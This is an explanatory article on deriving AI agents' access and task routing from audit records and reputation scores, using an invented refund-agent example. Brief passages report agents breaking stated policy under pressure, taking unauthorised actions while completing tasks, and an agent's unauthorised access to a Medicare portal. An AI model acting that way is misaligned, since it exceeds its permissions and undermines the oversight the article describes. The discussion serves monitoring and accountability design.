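# Using audit records to decide what AI agents may access and which tasks they receive

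## What does it mean for an agent's record to decide its access and its work?

An AI agent is a language model that runs with tools and instructions, so it can act as well as produce text. It might search a company's files, edit code or move money. The software around an agent can keep an audit record of what the agent did, what permissions it had at the time and, if anyone checked, the outcome. A reputation score summarises that record in one or a few numbers. An organisation can then use the score to decide what the agent may do and which jobs it gets, decisions a manager would otherwise make by hand.

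The idea is familiar from seller ratings and credit reports, but it is much less settled for AI agents. In 2026, most designs for agents are proposals, vendor architectures or simulations.

### One refund from start to finish

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for her $40 back. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy and calls a payment tool with the order number and the amount.

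That call goes through a policy engine before it can reach the payment system. A policy engine is software outside the agent that checks each requested action against rules and allows or denies it. Two checks happen here, and they are easy to confuse. Authentication establishes who is asking, in this case by checking that the request carries the refund agent's credentials. Authorisation decides whether the identified agent may perform this action on this resource. The shop lets the agent refund up to $50 alone and requires a human's approval above that, so the $40 refund goes through.

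These terms come from ordinary computer security. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the policy engine makes and logs the decision, while separate components open or close the connection. The guide also links the two checks by making access depend partly on the level of confidence in the requester's identity.

After the payment goes out, the shop's software logs the agent, the order, the amount, the rule that allowed the payment, and the person whose authority the agent acted on. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that many systems instead log an agent's call on a user's behalf as if the user had made it, and recommends credentials that identify both the human and the agent.

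At this point the shop doesn't know whether the refund was right, because the log entry looks the same whether the money went to an honest customer or to a fraudster who sent someone else's photo of a cracked kettle. The shop judges the refund later, when the warehouse opens the returned box or someone in finance checks a sample of the month's refunds, and it records the verdict beside the action. Suppose the shop has checked 200 of the agent's refunds and found 196 correct. The simplest score is the share that were correct, which is 98%.

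The shop now uses the score to decide what the agent may do. An agent that scores at least 95% over at least 200 checked refunds may issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval, so a $120 refund that would have waited for a human last week goes out immediately this week. The shop could also use the score for routing, which means choosing which of several agents receives a task. If it runs two refund agents, its queue software might send a difficult dispute to the one with the better score. In both cases, the agent's next log entries will come from different work than its earlier ones, and its next score will be based on those entries.

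### Reputation and trust

Why 95%? Nothing in the record produces that figure. The shop picked it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, distinguishes reputation from trust. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a threshold that a delegator, the party handing over the task, sets privately for a particular context. An agent with a high overall reputation can therefore still fall short of the threshold a delegator sets for a high-stakes task.

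A jeweller looking at the same 196 out of 200 might well refuse to let the agent refund a $4,000 ring. She and the kettle shop agree about the agent's past, but a mistake would lose her more money.

The paper is not entirely consistent about what trust means. Shortly before drawing the distinction, Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent can do the task within its constraints and in line with what the delegator meant, which is different from a threshold. The belief should change with new evidence, while the threshold should change with the stakes. An organization that lowers its threshold from 95% to 90% because an agent has performed well has counted the same evidence twice, once in the agent's score and once in the threshold. "Trust threshold" is a safer name for the threshold than "trust".

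The kettle shop keeps its record in its own database, where no outsider can inspect it, so the record is not public. A public record matters in the open market that Tomašev and colleagues mostly have in mind, where agents hire other agents they have never dealt with. The distinction still applies in a weaker form inside a single company, where several departments can consult one record but each has to choose its own threshold.

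### Permission and selection

Whether an agent may do a task and which agent should do it sound like similar questions, and one score can inform both. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed design for decentralised networks of agents, handles both in one policy engine. The engine ranks agents by their performance in the relevant kind of work when it allocates tasks, and it also determines how much data and which tools each agent can access.

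The same scores can lead to opposite decisions under the two uses. Permission compares each agent with a fixed bar, which all of them may fail, while selection compares agents with each other, so one always comes first. Suppose the shop has three refund agents, with scores of 91%, 93% and 94%. Under the 95% rule, none of them may send out a $120 refund alone. If the shop's software only looks for the best available agent, it gives the refund to the one with 94% without checking whether that score meets the bar. The sensible order is to apply the bar first and then rank the agents that pass. Tomašev and colleagues suggest something close to this when they describe reputation as a filter in the early matching of agents to tasks.

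Choosing an agent for a task also requires information that its record doesn't contain, because the agent with the best record may be busy. Tomašev and colleagues want a delegator to look beyond reputation scores to the agent's current load, its remaining budget and the space left in its context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once).

A permission can have several levels. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), a simulation study, maps a score onto several levels of authority, and Tomašev and colleagues would put spending caps and compulsory oversight on low-trust agents. The score can also determine how closely to check an agent's work, a job *AgentReputation* gives to the same policy engine. Checking high-scoring agents less saves money but also reduces the evidence behind their scores. If finance stops sampling the refund agent's payments because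 its score is high, the score will stay at 98% whatever the agent does.

### Access by reputation before AI agents

The idea of using an agent's record to decide its access and work predates language models. Cross, Field and Kurien's *Reputation-Based Authorization Decisions* (2008) is a Microsoft patent filed in December 2006. Windley, Daley and colleagues (2007) went further in *Using Reputation to Augment Explicit Authorization* by building a working version for blog comments.

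A website could give every logged-in user full privileges or have administrators grant privileges by hand, which is unworkable with a large number of users. Windley and colleagues replaced the administrator with a calculated score. When someone submits a comment, the blog software requests the writer's score. The software publishes the comment immediately if the score is above an upper threshold, deletes it if the score is below a lower one, and otherwise leaves the decision to a human moderator. Each result then goes back to the reputation server as feedback that may change the writer's score. Automatic results count too, so a comment that no moderator read could still affect how the system treated its writer next time.

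The blog system separates what is shared from what is private differently than Tomašev and colleagues do. Records of past interactions are shared, but each blog owner chooses the thresholds and the formula that turns the records into a score, so there is no single reputation to look up. This is more work for everyone, but it limits the effect of mistakes. A bad formula gives people the wrong score on only one blog, whereas a bad public score affects an agent wherever anyone consults it.

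Windley and colleagues acknowledged that scores of this kind are inexact, so they let in some people who do not deserve it and shut out some who do, and that users can behave in ways that inflate them. They also thought reputation largely irrelevant to questions like who should see medical records. A blog is a low-risk place to try the idea, since a wrong decision usually affects only one comment.

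Defence researchers, by contrast, worried that fixed rules were keeping information from people who urgently needed it. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a concept paper on sharing classified information, proposed weighing the operational need for a document against the security risk of releasing it. Troops under heavy fire might then get a document that the normal rules would withhold. Past decisions would inform later ones, because knowing which releases had led to leaks should improve later estimates of risk. McGraw (2009), in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, presented the same approach for the US National Security Agency.

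Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, a report from IBM and the US Defense Department, gave the idea some arithmetic. They defined risk as the expected damage:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

The system denies access when the risk is above a "hard boundary" and approves it when the risk is below a "soft boundary". In between, it grants access but takes precautions, such as extra auditing, or counts the risk against the user. For the last option, Cheng and colleagues proposed something like a credit card. Each user has a line of risk credit, and an unusual access uses up the amount by which its risk exceeds the soft boundary. If the soft boundary is 10 and the access carries a risk of 14, it uses 4 units of credit. The organisation periodically compares what the user achieved with the risk credit used, and can adjust the credit line accordingly.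 Good results can raise it, but only within a total that the organisation caps in advance.

The formula also shows why the jeweller and the kettle shop can draw such different conclusions from the same record. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a wrong refund loses the full amount, the expected loss is 80 cents on a $40 refund and $80 on a $4,000 one. The $80 figure assumes that the agent's error rate on kettles also holds for rings, which nobody has checked.

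NIST's zero trust guide, SP 800-207, brought history into a general scheme for company networks. "Zero trust" means that no user or device gets access just for being inside the network, and that the system repeatedly re-evaluates trust. A policy engine decides whether to grant access using what NIST calls a trust algorithm. The algorithm's inputs include the request, what the organisation knows about the requester and the device, the resource's requirements and current threat intelligence. Some versions require the requester to meet every criterion on a list, while others compare a weighted score with a threshold for that resource. The algorithm can also be either "singular", treating each request in isolation, or "contextual", taking the requester's recent history into account. NIST considers contextual algorithms ideal but concedes that existing infrastructure may not always support them.

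NIST uses the history to detect departures from habit, so its guidance does not endorse reputation scores. In its example, an employee in human resources who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day suddenly opens more than 100, and the system raises an alert because someone may have stolen the account. Suppose the refund agent pays out 100 refunds a day and gets 10 of them wrong, every day, in the same way. A check for unusual behaviour would not stop it, because its behaviour never changes. To catch that agent, the shop needs verdicts on whether the refunds were correct.

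### When the agent changes and its name does not

A blog account usually belongs to a person, who will be much the same next week. The refund agent can change within an hour if somebody rewrites a paragraph of its instructions or the shop moves it to a newer model, yet it keeps the same account name, credentials and 98% record.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) treats an agent as a combination (M, Σ, P), where M is the underlying language model, Σ is the agent's defined identity, including its persona and its memory of past episodes, and P is the way people pose tasks to it. A model update replaces M with M′ and leaves Σ and P unchanged. Because language models vary from one run to the next even without an update, the paper proposes first running the unchanged agent in two separate sessions. A difference between the old and new agents counts as "identity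 drift" only if it is larger than the difference between those two sessions. For the shop, this would mean putting a batch of old complaints through the current agent twice and the updated agent once before letting the updated agent inherit anything. The shop would also have to check the refunds the agent actually makes, because the paper warns that an agent may state its commitment to a policy and then break it under pressure.

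Undoing a change may not restore the agent's old behaviour either. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, in which a larger model from the same family scored the behaviour. The agent began with a self-description that stressed caution. The experimenter replaced this with one that stressed quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under it, and then restored the original wording. The agent kept its memories and stayed more decisive than at the start. One small test on an older model doesn't establish how common this is, but it suggests that operators who revert a bad prompt should check the agent's stored memory before restoring its earlier score.

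It can be unclear what a score belongs to when an agent outlives a session, a model version or a host. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for long-lived agents, describes the general problem as working out which properties still belong to such an agent. For audit records, a practical first step is to identify the setup behind each run. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a company that wants to show that its deployed agent is the one it documented needs run records that identify the model, the version of each tool's specification and the controls in force, such as an approval gate. With those identifiers, the shop could at least tell which of its 200 checked refunds came from the agent it is running today.

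The current version of the agent may have made hardly any of the checked refunds. If finance checks 50 refunds a week and the shop edits the prompt every Monday, no version will ever reach the 200 checked refunds that the rule requires. The shop can restart the count after each edit and never raise the limit, or it can carry the old score forward and let an untested version spend up to $200 based on refunds that an earlier version made.

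## What does an audit record prove about an agent?

Prompt edits are one problem with the shop's 98% score. The shop also has to decide how far to believe the 200 entries the score is based on. An entry in an audit record contains several claims, and a safeguard for one may not protect the others.

### What a usable record contains

The agent can now send the $120 refund without human approval. For anyone to judge that refund later, the shop needs roughly the following.

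| Field | For the $120 refund |
|---|---|
| Who acted | The refund agent, with its model version, prompt and list of tools |
| For whom | The customer who asked, the shop, and any agent that passed the task on |
| Permission | Refunds up to $200 without approval, under version 7 of the refund policy |
| Inputs | The complaint, the photo, the order, and the returns policy as the agent read it |
| Action | The payment call with its full arguments, plus any earlier attempts |
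| Outcome | Paid on 3 June; the warehouse confirmed the damage on 12 June |

The policy version is easy to forget, but an auditor needs it to judge whether the refund was allowed. The same refund would have been a violation under the old $50 limit.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how records with thousands of entries can still be useless. A log may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. Or a log may show that an agent read customer records and sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and a human had approved the rewrite. Without those steps, an auditor can't distinguish ordinary work from an attempt to get around the policy.

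They also give policy checks three possible results. For a policy π and a record L, π(L) can be "comply", "violate" or ⊥, which means that nobody can decide from the record. The result is always ⊥ when the policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200, but its log has no field for approvals. Nobody can then tell from the log whether a $300 refund complied, and logging more refunds in the same format won't help.

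Such missing fields seem to be common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that replayed existing agent logs through software for checking rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could do little more than flag risky types of action when a rule depended on history.

Shah and Kathrotia want the harness (the code that runs between calls to the model) to write the audit entries. The model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong, so it is poor evidence. They would also keep the log in a store that the agent can't modify.

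There is no agreed list of required fields yet. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that a NIST centre received around 650 emailed responses to its February concept paper on the subject, and that it is still unsettled which evidence the market should require and when. A fuller record would also reduce customers' privacy, because the shop would be storing their messages and photos. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed fingerprints and restricting access to the full text. Nian and colleagues concede they haven't worked out how to reconcile detailed records with laws that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible.

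### Complete, unaltered, correctly attributed, true

People tend to call a log "trustworthy" as if that were a single property. The shop's log could fail in four ways, each without the others:

- It is incomplete. The agent made 230 refunds, but 30 went through an old payment tool that writes no log entries.
- Someone altered it. An employee changed a "wrong" verdict to "correct" before the quarterly review.
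- It names the wrong agent. Two refund agents share a set of credentials, and the log puts both agents' work under one name.
- Its judgement is false. Finance marked a refund "correct" because the photo showed a cracked kettle, but it was somebody else's kettle.

Cryptography deals well with the altered verdict. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any input into a short fingerprint, and each new entry eₙ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

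hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If somebody edits entry 50, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A digital signature also lets an outsider check the entries without relying on the shop's own system. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures.

An operator who controls both the store and the signing key can still rewrite the history and sign it again. Shah and Kathrotia exclude this threat from their design, which is reasonable for a company auditing its own agents but much less so for a stranger deciding whether to hire one. The stranger would want someone other than the operator to have kept a dated copy of the fingerprints.

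A signature identifies a key, so it only partly helps to identify the right agent. IETF's *Authority Documents and Scoped Authority for Agent-Action Evidence* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document, not yet a standard), points out that verifying a signature doesn't establish why anyone should accept the key or whether its holder had authority for the action. It proposes separate signed documents to establish both. If the shop's two refund agents share a key, every signature will be valid, but the shop still won't know which agent paid a given refund.

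*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) also separates evidence that a request satisfied the policy from evidence that the action took place. The paper proposes a cryptographic proof of authorisation that can keep some of the underlying facts private, and maps an existing prototype onto the idea. Such a proof could show that the $120 refund was within the rules even if the payment system then crashed and the customer never received the money.

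Signatures can't reveal that an entry was never written. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels among the problems their design leaves open. Nian and colleagues' measure of coverage has a related limitation, since it can't by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that happened but wasn't recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. The shop can check payments more easily by comparing the log with its bank statement, where the 30 missing refunds would appear. File reads don't appear on a bank statement, so it is harder to establish that the log is complete for an agent that only reads files.

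Cryptography also doesn't make a verdict true. A clerk with authority to record verdicts can lie, and the false entry will still carry a valid signature. A second clerk's signature helps only if that clerk looks at the kettle. The 196 "correct" verdicts are therefore only as reliable as the checks that produced them, and verification strength measures how reliable those checks are.

Automatic checks can also produce false verdicts by accident. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents, one developer described a check that couldn't reach the data it needed and returned "valid" anyway. The developer's fix was to add a third result, "did not run", to pass and fail. The shop should do the same with refunds that finance hasn't looked at.

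### How close current agents come

*Auditable Agents* is the most direct attempt to define what a record has to support. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish afterwards what it did, whether that complied with policy and who was responsible. They break this into five dimensions:

- Action recoverability: can an auditor reconstruct the actions that matter?
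- Lifecycle coverage: does the record include the surrounding steps, such as retries, approvals and handovers?
- Policy checkability: does it contain enough to decide whether the agent complied?
- Responsibility attribution: can an auditor trace the action back through everyone who contributed?
- Evidence integrity: would anyone notice if the record had changed?

An organisation sets its own minimum for each dimension, and the paper gives no guidance on where to set them. The dimensions don't measure whether the outcome was good. They show only whether the agent complied with a stated policy that software can check mechanically. The refund to the fraudster with the borrowed photo could pass all five, because the agent followed the rules and the log recorded everything faithfully. This isn't a flaw in a framework for accountability, but a reputation score based on compliance alone would count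 that refund as a success.

The paper's evidence on the state of current projects is indirect. A tool called Agent Audit scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and produced 617 security findings. It classed 269 as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the language model without validating it. Nian and colleagues argue that a project with such gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan didn't measure the records, and its findings are warnings about code, not counts of incidents or logging faults.

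The paper's performance results are more useful to system designers. Aegis, a policy engine, checks each tool call before it runs, can hold it for a human to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so someone waiting for a refund wouldn't notice the difference. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

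So an organisation can't easily use speed as an excuse for not keeping a decent log. But the 8.3 milliseconds don't include the time a person takes to approve a held call, or the time needed to check an outcome, such as by opening a returned box to look at the kettle. Aegis doesn't check outcomes, which is the part that takes the most work.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. They built all the tools that supplied their evidence, looked only at open-source projects, and never ran a complete audit of a deployed system.

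### When several agents contribute to one action

Suppose the shop adds an intake agent, which reads customers' messages and passes a summary to the refund agent. A customer writes to complain about a broken blender and mentions that a replacement has already arrived. The intake agent leaves the replacement out of its summary, so the refund agent finds the order and sends $120. When finance later marks the refund as wrong, the refund agent's score falls and the intake agent's score doesn't change, because the log lists the refund under the refund agent's name.

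*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes the human user, the operator that deploys the agents, the orchestrator agent that plans the work, the sub-agents and the tools. It traces authority through these parties, from the person who had it to whoever used it, and separately traces information, from its source to the action it influenced. In the blender case, authority was passed along correctly, and the mistake is visible only when the information is traced. A log that records who delegated to whom but discards the original message would not reveal the mistake.

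Most current logging is weaker than that. Even Aegis records the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full delegation chain above it. Attributing every outcome to the last agent in the chain is the easy default, but it will penalize agents just for carrying out the final step, such as a payment.

Approvals can mislead in the same way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a human who can see the tools each agent uses but not the combined sequence. The example is hypothetical and comes from a list of threats generated with AI help and reviewed by an expert, but it identifies a gap in the table of fields above. A manager's name in the approval field proves that somebody clicked "approve" with her credentials, but it is little evidence of what was on her screen.

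It is hard to identify the cause of a failure from logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite Who&When, a benchmark made of logs from multi-agent systems that failed. The best of the three initial methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Newer models may well do better, but the low figure is a reason to worry about having a language model read the logs and assign blame automatically.

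If the logs are missing, the agents' text may still hold some evidence. Nian and colleagues tested a method that makes small, secretly keyed changes to the probabilities with which each agent chooses its words, so that an auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote what. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces) to the right agent. When they removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. The method might help settle which agent wrote a misleading summary, but it isn't nearly accurate enough to decide which agent loses its permissions, and it can't trace actions that contain no prose, such as payments.

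Sometimes more than one party is responsible for an action. The refund agent could have opened the customer's original message but didn't. A good record would show both failures, but the shop would still have to decide how to divide the blame.

### Faults that nobody notices at the time

The missing line about the replacement blender raised no error. Every program worked as its programmers intended, and the log would have shown a successful run.

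Shah and Kathrotia think many serious failures occur when the harness moves information from one place to another. For example, long-running agents periodically compress their history into a summary to save space. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. A customer-service agent told at nine o'clock never to refund gift cards might have lost that instruction by noon. When agents merged old memories, they could also keep a claim but drop the restrictions its source had placed on it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.

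In one of their examples, an agent abandons a mistaken line of work, and the harness deletes the text from the next request. The inference server, the machine that runs the model, can still keep intermediate calculations from that text. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these leftover calculations changed a decision they should not have affected. An auditor reading the request would find nothing wrong, because the deleted text isn't in it.

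Shah and Kathrotia propose logging each of these transfers, with fingerprints of the input and output. They tested a version on 240 runs in which they had planted faults, and report that it located root causes and caught violations that ordinary tool logs missed. Planted faults are probably easier to catch than ones nobody has thought of.

A run with a good result can also contain a fault. Shah and Kathrotia mention a workplace benchmark on which agents often completed the task correctly but also took an unauthorised action. If the shop's outcome field records only whether the customer got the right amount, such a run counts as a success.

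Verdicts can therefore arrive late, sometimes by months. In the Medicare portal case, an OpenAI agent accessed the portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about the access in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. A reputation score computed in July would have counted the run as clean. Protecting the log from tampering would not have changed that score, because nobody had yet recorded anything bad about the run.

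Nian and colleagues call the time between a violation and its discovery "audit detection latency". They treat it as a diagnostic measure rather than a requirement, so a system can qualify as auditable even if violations take a very long time to discover. That makes sense if the purpose is to assign responsibility eventually, but it is a problem for a score used to grant permissions every week.

Suppose the refund agent made 300 refunds in June. By 1 July, finance has checked 200 and found 4 wrong, for a score of 98%. If the shop's software counts the 100 unchecked refunds as correct, the score rises to 98.7%. In September, chargebacks and returned boxes show that 14 of those 100 were also wrong. The agent's true score for June was 282 out of 300, or 94%, below the shop's 95% bar. By then, the agent has been sending refunds of up to $200 without approval for two months.

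The shop can limit the damage by storing the date of each action separately from the date of its verdict, and by leaving unchecked work out of the score. Neither step would have revealed the 14 bad refunds in July, but the shop could have seen that a third of June's work was still unchecked. When it learned of the bad refunds, it could also have identified every decision that relied on the old score.

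### Which agent does the record describe?

Even when an audit verdict is true, it has to be clear what the verdict applies to. An agent's results depend on its model, prompt, tools and harness, and on the operator that runs it on particular data under particular rules.

The harness alone can make a large difference to an agent's performance. Shah and Kathrotia cite one comparison in which coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to a factor of 40 in tokens used per solved task, and another in which the ranking of models reversed when the harness changed. If a record lists only the model, readers may therefore credit the model with something the harness did.

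ArkForge, a company that sells verification for agents, gives a sample record that handles part of this. It contains the model's name, a reference to the authorisation, fingerprints of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the tool list and the output, and a signature over the whole record. Finance could use the prompt's fingerprint to separate refunds made before an edit from those made after it, but a corrected typo changes the fingerprint as completely as a new refund rule does. The record identifies the model only by name and has no field for the agent's inputs or for a later verdict on its output. ArkForge offers the sample as an illustration, without evidence about how well the approach works.

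Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) starts earlier, when developers build the agent. Its software signs an "agent card", a machine-readable description of the agent, together with evidence of the source and process the developers used to build it. The system that manages the running agents then checks the signed bundle. This ties the description to a particular build, which would help the shop establish that it is running the agent its supplier released. The signature can't cover what the agent stores in memory after launch.

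Different mistakes belong to different levels, so the score can't be attached to just one of them. If the model misreads dates, the same error may appear in every shop that uses the model. If the shop's prompt gives the wrong return period, the error belongs to that prompt and doesn't affect shops with their own prompts. If the shop forgot to update its returns policy, the agent may have applied the policy correctly, and replacing the agent would not fix the problem. Recording the model, prompt and policy versions in separate fields lets the shop group the refunds by whichever one is at fault.

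The operator also contributes to good results. The kettle shop's agent earned its 196 correct verdicts while the finance department watched it and a $50 limit kept it from handling larger refunds. The 98% therefore reflects the agent and the finance department together, and a jeweller who installs the same model with the same prompt and tools gets only the agent. Operators can also exploit the ambiguity by keeping a name with a good record or dropping one with a bad record.

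## How is a record turned into a reputation score?

After the shop settles which agent its entries describe, it must choose what to count. Suppose finance checks 50 refunds in the week after a prompt edit. The agent made 400 tool calls to handle them and paid out $3,000. Four refunds, totaling $600, were wrong, each because of one bad call. Only one of the four also broke the written refund policy.

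| What the shop counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 396 of 400 tool calls were right | 99% |
| Tasks | 46 of 50 refunds were right | 92% |
| Violations | 49 of 50 refunds followed the policy | 98% |
| Losses | $2,400 of $3,000 went out correctly | 80% |

All four figures are accurate. An agent could raise the 99% by adding small steps, such as looking up every order twice, without handling a single refund better. The 98% would include the refund for the borrowed photo as a success. The 80% is closest to what the shop cares about when it sets a spending limit, but one large refund can change it a lot, so it takes more checks to stabilize.

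Some recorded failures aren't the agent's fault. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a fault in the packaging or the grading can cause a failing benchmark score, which is then misleading about the agent even though it is correct for that run. If the bank's payment service was down on Tuesday, the shop has to decide whether Tuesday's failed refunds count, and it should do so before it knows which agent the decision helps.

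### The Beta score

The plain success rate is misleading for short records. An agent that has handled one refund correctly scores 100% and outranks one that has handled 92 out of 100 correctly. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed the standard remedy in *The Beta Reputation System*, with online marketplaces such as eBay in mind.

Suppose the agent has a fixed but unknown probability p of getting a refund right. Before seeing any refunds, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of seeing s successes and f failures in a particular order is pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each value of p after seeing them is proportional to that same expression. Statisticians call the resulting curve a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. The score is the average of p under the curve, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

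score = ∫ p · pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ dp = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. For the 46 correct and 4 wrong refunds, it gives 47/52, or about 0.90, slightly below the actual success rate of 0.92. An agent with no record gets 1/2. Jøsang and Ismail's example has seven good outcomes and one bad one, which gives 0.8. They mistakenly call this the most likely value. It is the average, and the curve peaks at 7/8.

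The average corrects the ranking but doesn't show how much evidence there is, which an interval does. The intervals below cover the middle 95% of each curve.

| Correct refunds | Beta score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.91 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
| 46 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| 92 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.96 |
| 196 of 200 | 0.98 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

An agent with one success in one attempt could have almost any error rate. Records of nine in nine and 92 in 100 get nearly the same score, but an agent that gets a quarter of its refunds wrong could easily produce the first. The kettle shop's rule of 95% over 200 checks looks reasonable for the agent with 196 correct, whose interval starts at about 0.95, but it also passes an agent with 190 correct, whose interval starts at about 0.91. A cautious shop could instead require the bottom of the interval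 to meet the threshold.

These intervals assume that p is the same for every refund in the record and that each refund is separate evidence. Ten wrong refunds caused by one bad line in the prompt are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Jøsang and Ismail also let some outcomes count for more than others. A partly satisfactory transaction can add half a success and half a failure, and feedback from a reviewer with a poor reputation can count for less. The shop could likewise weight verdicts by verification strength, so that one based on a photo counts for less than one based on an opened box. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving valuable transactions more weight so that trivial ones don't dominate, but a single large transaction can then produce a high score by itself. If the jeweller counts one unit for every $40, a correct refund on a $4,000 ring counts as 100 successes and produces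 a score of 101/102, or 99%, even though she has checked only one refund.

### Letting old evidence fade

A long good record makes the score slow to reflect a change in the agent. Suppose a bad prompt edit cuts the refund agent's accuracy from 98% to 80%. If the record held 200 checked refunds before the edit, the Beta score should fall below 95% after about 35 more checks. If it held 2,000, the same drop should take nearly 400 checks, which would take finance eight weeks.

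Jøsang and Ismail's answer is to shrink both totals before adding each new outcome. With x equal to 1 for a correct refund and 0 for a wrong one:

s ← λs + x  and  f ← λf + (1 − x)

The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.9, the two totals never add up to more than 10, so the score depends mostly on the last ten or so refunds. Jøsang and Ismail consider an agent with 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. Its score ends at 0.5 without forgetting and at about 0.14 with λ = 0.9.

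Forgetting also caps the score. At λ = 0.9, a flawless record never counts for more than ten successes, which give a score of 11/12, or 0.92, so no agent could reach the shop's 95% bar. Reaching it would require λ of at least 0.944. A designer who chooses the forgetting factor and the threshold separately could lock out every agent without noticing.

An exponential moving average is a close relative that drops the imaginary outcomes and keeps only one number:

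new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × x

An outcome from k steps ago has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ, so the effective memory is about 1/(1 − λ) outcomes. *MiniRep* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of debating agents, uses λ = 0.85 in one of its scoring methods, for a memory of about seven. If the shop did the same, one wrong refund would lower the agent's score from 98% to 83%, and it would need eight correct refunds in a row to get back above 95%. A short memory can also overrate an agent. One that gets every tenth refund wrong would climb back to just over 95% before each mistake. Using a moving average assumes that the agent has been stable over the effective memory, and seven outcomes are too few to distinguish a 90% agent from a 98% one.

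The average also doesn't reflect how many outcomes went into it. *SGTO-MAS* (2026), a proposed security scheme for groups of agents, therefore adds a correction that limits the scores of agents with few observed interactions.

Ordinary code should do the arithmetic. In one condition of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiating language models, the model rates its counterparts, chooses the weights and reports the new moving average, and the experimenters use the numbers as reported. That is a sensible way to test whether a model can follow a trust formula, but in a system that controls real access, a calculation error could give the wrong agent access to a bank account.

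Designers also have to choose what makes evidence lose weight. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists scores related to the Beta score that discount evidence by position in the sequence, by period, by observation or by age. The choice matters when agents work at different speeds. With a memory of 200 outcomes, a mistake fades from an agent's score in about five hours if the agent has 1,000 checked tasks a day, but takes nearly three weeks if it has ten.

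And if an agent does nothing for a while? *MiniRep* leaves its score alone. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which covers add-on packages for agents, reduces an idle package's score by a fixed proportion per day:

T(t) = T₀ · e^(−0.01t), with t in days

The score halves about every 69 days until somebody updates the package and the system assesses it again. This makes some sense for software, because neglected packages collect known security holes. Applied to the refund agent, the same rule would cut a score of 98% to 49% after ten weeks without work, about the score of an agent that got half its refunds wrong. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain, instead shrinks both Beta parameters by the same proportion. Halving 47 and 5 gives 23.5 and 2.5, which leaves the score at 0.90 but widens the interval. That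 seems more accurate, because what the shop has lost is recent evidence. This change affects access only if the access rule uses the interval or the sample size.

### Making failures count for more

Many designers want agents to gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. The simplest method is to count each mistake as k mistakes. An agent with 100 correct refunds and no mistakes has a Beta score of 0.99. One mistake lowers the score to 0.98 if k = 1 and to 0.90 if k = 10. With k = 10, the agent then needs 108 correct refunds in a row to reach 0.95.

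The result is no longer an estimate of how often the agent succeeds. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) works out where such a score ends up for an agent that breaks the rules at a constant rate p:

long-run score = (1 − p) / (1 + (k − 1)p)

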